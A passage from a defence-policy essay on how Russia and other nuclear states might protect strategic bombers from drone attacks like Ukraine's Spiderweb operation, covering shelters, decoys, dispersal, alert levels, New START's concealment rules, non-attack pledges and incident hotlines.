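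It is unclear how strong the shelters will be. The Ukrainian report *На авіабазі "Енгельс" будують 17 захисних ангарів* (UNIAN) describes them as probably light panel structures, each about 65 by 60 metres, with room in total for up to a quarter of Russia's roughly 70 heavy bombers. According to TWZ, even a fragile shelter could protect against smaller drones and hide whether a bomber is inside. An attacker would then have to use some drones on empty shelters.

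The work was still unfinished in the autumn. Digging for the first of 16 planned hangars began in September, and a satellite image from 12 October showed three hangar frames on new foundations in the same region, according to the Lithuanian report *Ant asfalto nupieštų siluetų neužteko* (Lrytas, 2026). Those 16 may overlap with the 17 at Engels-2.

Most of Russia's heavy bombers were at Ukrainka air base. Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base* cites a November count of 47 there, apparently in the open with no physical protection. Trench Art's *91% of Russia's Bear Bombers Are Parked Wing-to-Wing at 1 Base* describes many of the Tu-95s as parked almost wingtip to wingtip. Russia seems to be relying on distance to protect the aircraft, but crowding them together would make a successful attack by truck-launched drones more damaging.

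### Decoys and dispersal

Decoys make an attacker waste drones. Russia has put discarded aircraft at its bomber bases and painted the outlines of bombers on the concrete. A painted bomber casts no shadow and looks flat from a low angle, so it is more likely to fool someone studying a satellite image than a pilot watching live video. Discarded aircraft make much better decoys. At Ivanovo, drones landed on two A-50 radar planes that may not have been in service. But decoys did not save the Tu-95 that Ukraine destroyed at Engels-2 in July 2026 (TechRadar, *Split in half from space*). The analyst Michael Kofman discussed with ChinaTalk why the US military has "no culture of decoys".

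Dispersal reduces the chance of losing every bomber in one attack. Spiderweb destroyed bombers at two of five bases, so suppose that each truck has a 40 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that a successful truck destroys every bomber at its base, which is generous to the attacker. If all the bombers are at one base and the attacker sends five trucks there, the chance that at least one truck succeeds and destroys them all is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. If the bombers are spread evenly over five bases and the attacker sends one truck to each, the attacker destroys 40 per cent of them on average but has only a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all.

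That calculation leaves out the defences. Five bases need five sets of radars and jammers, which would cost $370 million at CBO's price, and remote airfields usually have very little of this equipment. The Cipher Brief says the American plan for wartime dispersal did not allow for cheap drones finding the dispersed aircraft. Bombers are also harder to move than fighters because they need long runways, special weapons and larger maintenance crews.

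### Bombers kept ready to take off

Putting bombers back on ground alert could make a drone attack more damaging. The bombers still could not take off in time, and an aircraft full of fuel burns more easily than an empty one. If the aircraft were carrying nuclear weapons, a fire would be very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion but could spread radioactive material. Any bombers that return to nuclear alert would therefore need cover and drone defences first.

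Drones attacking an airfield cannot reach bombers already in the air, but keeping bombers airborne is very expensive. Keeping ten B-52s in the air all the time would take 87,600 flight hours a year, or about 1,150 for each of the 76 in the fleet, three times the rate that Wohlstetter reported for American bombers in the 1950s. It also risks accidents. In January 1968 a B-52 on airborne alert crashed in Greenland with four nuclear bombs and scattered plutonium over the ice, and the United States ended the practice.

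### How protection looks to an enemy

Shelters, nets and other passive protection reduce what an enemy gains from surprise without making the bombers any better at attacking. They raise the threshold for striking first by increasing the damage an attacker would suffer in retaliation. The effect is small for a large nuclear force. On the curve used earlier for an American first strike on Russia, saving half the Russian bombers would raise the American threshold only from 0.95 to about 0.97. Light shelters help against drones, but they would not save that many bombers from nuclear missiles.

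Sudden dispersal and higher alert also save aircraft, but an enemy may see them as preparation to attack. Imagine a rival that starts with a 2 per cent suspicion of an attack. It believes that a country about to attack would disperse its bombers first 80 per cent of the time, and that a country with no such plan would do so in 10 per cent of tense weeks. Seeing the bombers scatter should raise its suspicion to about 14 per cent. If the country practises so often that its bombers scatter in 70 per cent of such weeks anyway, the same sight should raise it only to 2.3 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

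Regular practice therefore makes dispersal less alarming, but it also helps a real attacker hide its preparations, as the RAND analysts feared in 1956. Advance notice helps with part of this problem. Under a 1989 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year. A government that has just received a drone warning cannot wait 14 days, so it would have to explain the dispersal as it happened.

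During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States sent more than 180 medium bombers to dozens of other airfields and kept part of its B-52 force in the air. These measures protected the bombers and were also meant to frighten Moscow. Observers cannot easily separate the two purposes, and governments that take such measures often prefer to leave the distinction unclear.

### Did New START keep the bombers in the open?

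After Spiderweb, many commentators said that arms control had obliged Russia to leave its bombers outside. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia’s nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* says New START required bases to be visible to satellites, so the aircraft had to stay in the open. The site www1.ru (2025) carried much the same claim from Russian commentators.

New START did not require bombers to be parked outdoors. Article X banned concealment that stopped the other side from checking compliance by satellite, but it exempted "environmental shelters", structures that protect weapons from the weather. Centrum.cz's *Rusko staví betonové hangáry pro strategické bombardéry Tu-160 na základně Engels-2*, a Czech report, sets out this exception and describes outdoor parking as an established practice. The EurAsian Times' *“Sitting Ducks” For Ukraine!* also found no explicit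 requirement to park outside. The United States kept its B-2s in hangars the whole time the treaty was in force.

The confusion may come partly from START I, the 1991 treaty that expired in 2009. It let each side ask the other, a limited number of times a year, to put the bombers at a chosen base on open display. This rule would have been pointless if the bombers had to be outside all the time.

Cost and habit are a better explanation than New START for why Russia parked its bombers outdoors. Bombers are huge, which makes shelters expensive, and Russia had left its own outside for decades. Nobody was attacking them until 2022. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and it began building shelters at Engels-2 while the treaty was still formally in force.

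New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended its numerical limits, including the ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers that Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes. It also ended the ban on concealment and the promise by Russia and the United States not to interfere with each other's satellites. According to Centrum.cz, Russia had offered to keep to the central limits for another year without verification, and Washington gave no formal answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no long-term replacement was ready.

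For bombers the immediate change was small, since inspections had stopped years earlier and satellites still photograph the airfields. The change will matter more once the shelters are finished, because seventeen closed hangars at Engels-2 would leave outsiders unsure about as many as a quarter of Russia's heavy bombers. A future agreement could borrow from START I by letting each side ask the other to display its bombers briefly, which would keep the shelters useful and the count reasonably reliable.

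### Pledges not to attack

Rose Gottemoeller wants states to promise not to attack nuclear sites with conventional weapons. In Foreign Affairs she suggests starting with the areas around stored warheads, then covering all military nuclear facilities, and eventually inviting every country to join. Existing law does not cover most of this. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to nuclear power stations, but it does not mention bomber bases or warhead stores.

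Her precedent is a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan. Each country promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and the two have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992. The agreement covers power and research reactors, plants that make fuel or enrich uranium, reprocessing plants, and other sites with nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. It does not name airfields, missile bases or command centres. India could therefore strike Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, without obviously breaking the agreement. The lists are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either country has declared a warhead store.

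The agreement has lasted through the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025, and neither side is known to have attacked a listed site. That is encouraging, though neither had much to gain from bombing a reactor and spreading radiation near its own border. A state would find it much harder to refrain from attacking bombers that were firing missiles at its cities.

Ukraine would have had no good reason to accept a pledge that covered Russia's bombers, because they were launching conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and a promise to spare them would have given Russia a safe place to attack from. Engels-2 stores nuclear weapons for bombers, so a pledge covering the area around every warhead store might also protect the whole base, including the runway. Russia or any other country could then protect an ordinary airfield by moving a few warheads there, which would put nuclear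 weapons closer to the fighting.

A narrower pledge might work. It could cover silos, warhead bunkers and missile submarines in port, as long as they took no part in a conventional war, and exclude any bomber or base used in one. A country that wanted the pledge to cover part of its bomber fleet would have to keep those aircraft and their base out of conventional missions. Satellites could check some of this, but not which missile a crew had loaded inside a hangar. The United States has already given up the nuclear role of some of its bombers, but Russia would lose much of the flexibility that makes its bombers useful.

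Command systems are harder to protect with a pledge not to attack them. A country would have to say which antennas and communication centres carried nuclear orders, and an enemy that broke the pledge could use the list to choose targets. If the country listed every military communication centre, the enemy would reject the list. Governments could promise in general terms not to attack nuclear command, which would make a deliberate attack more politically damaging for the attacker. But that promise would not protect a site like Dubna, whose nuclear role, if any, the attacker does not know.

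### Channels for incidents

When nobody knows who sent the drones, a direct line lets a suspected government deny responsibility within minutes. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and centres for exchanging nuclear notifications since the late 1980s. Indian and Pakistani military commanders used their own line to arrange the ceasefire on 10 May 2025.

If a government only denies responsibility for a drone attack, that proves little, because a guilty government would deny it too. The denial is more convincing if the government also offers something a guilty one would be less likely to offer, such as help tracing the drones' parts or a halt to its own bomber flights. Three days after Spiderweb, when Russia already knew who was responsible, Trump assured Putin that he had not known about the attack. Reaching the right person in the first ten minutes would be much harder, and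 neither the United States nor Russia has publicly tested doing so for a drone attack.

### Gottemoeller's case for denial

Gottemoeller thinks nuclear states should rely less on threatening retaliation against conventional attacks and more on deterrence by denial, which means making such attacks unlikely to succeed. She would shift money from modernising nuclear weapons to protecting existing ones. The defences would need to be cheap and plentiful enough to use against swarms, and fast enough to work at short range. She also wants governments to reconsider nuclear threats they are unlikely to carry out.

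Her main example, Israel, gives her argument mixed support. Israel has some of the world's most developed missile defences, which stopped many of the weapons fired by Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis but did not persuade them to give up. Israel is now looking for cheaper defences.

A similar attack on bombers would remain tempting even against good defences. Suppose that Spiderweb cost a total of $25 million, a hundred times the price of its drones, and destroyed about $2 billion worth of aircraft. If defences prevented 95 per cent of that damage, the attacker would still destroy $100 million worth, four times what it spent. A country already at war might well try, though it would risk agents it could not easily replace. But the defender would lose perhaps one bomber instead of twelve, and would have much less reason to fear for the rest.
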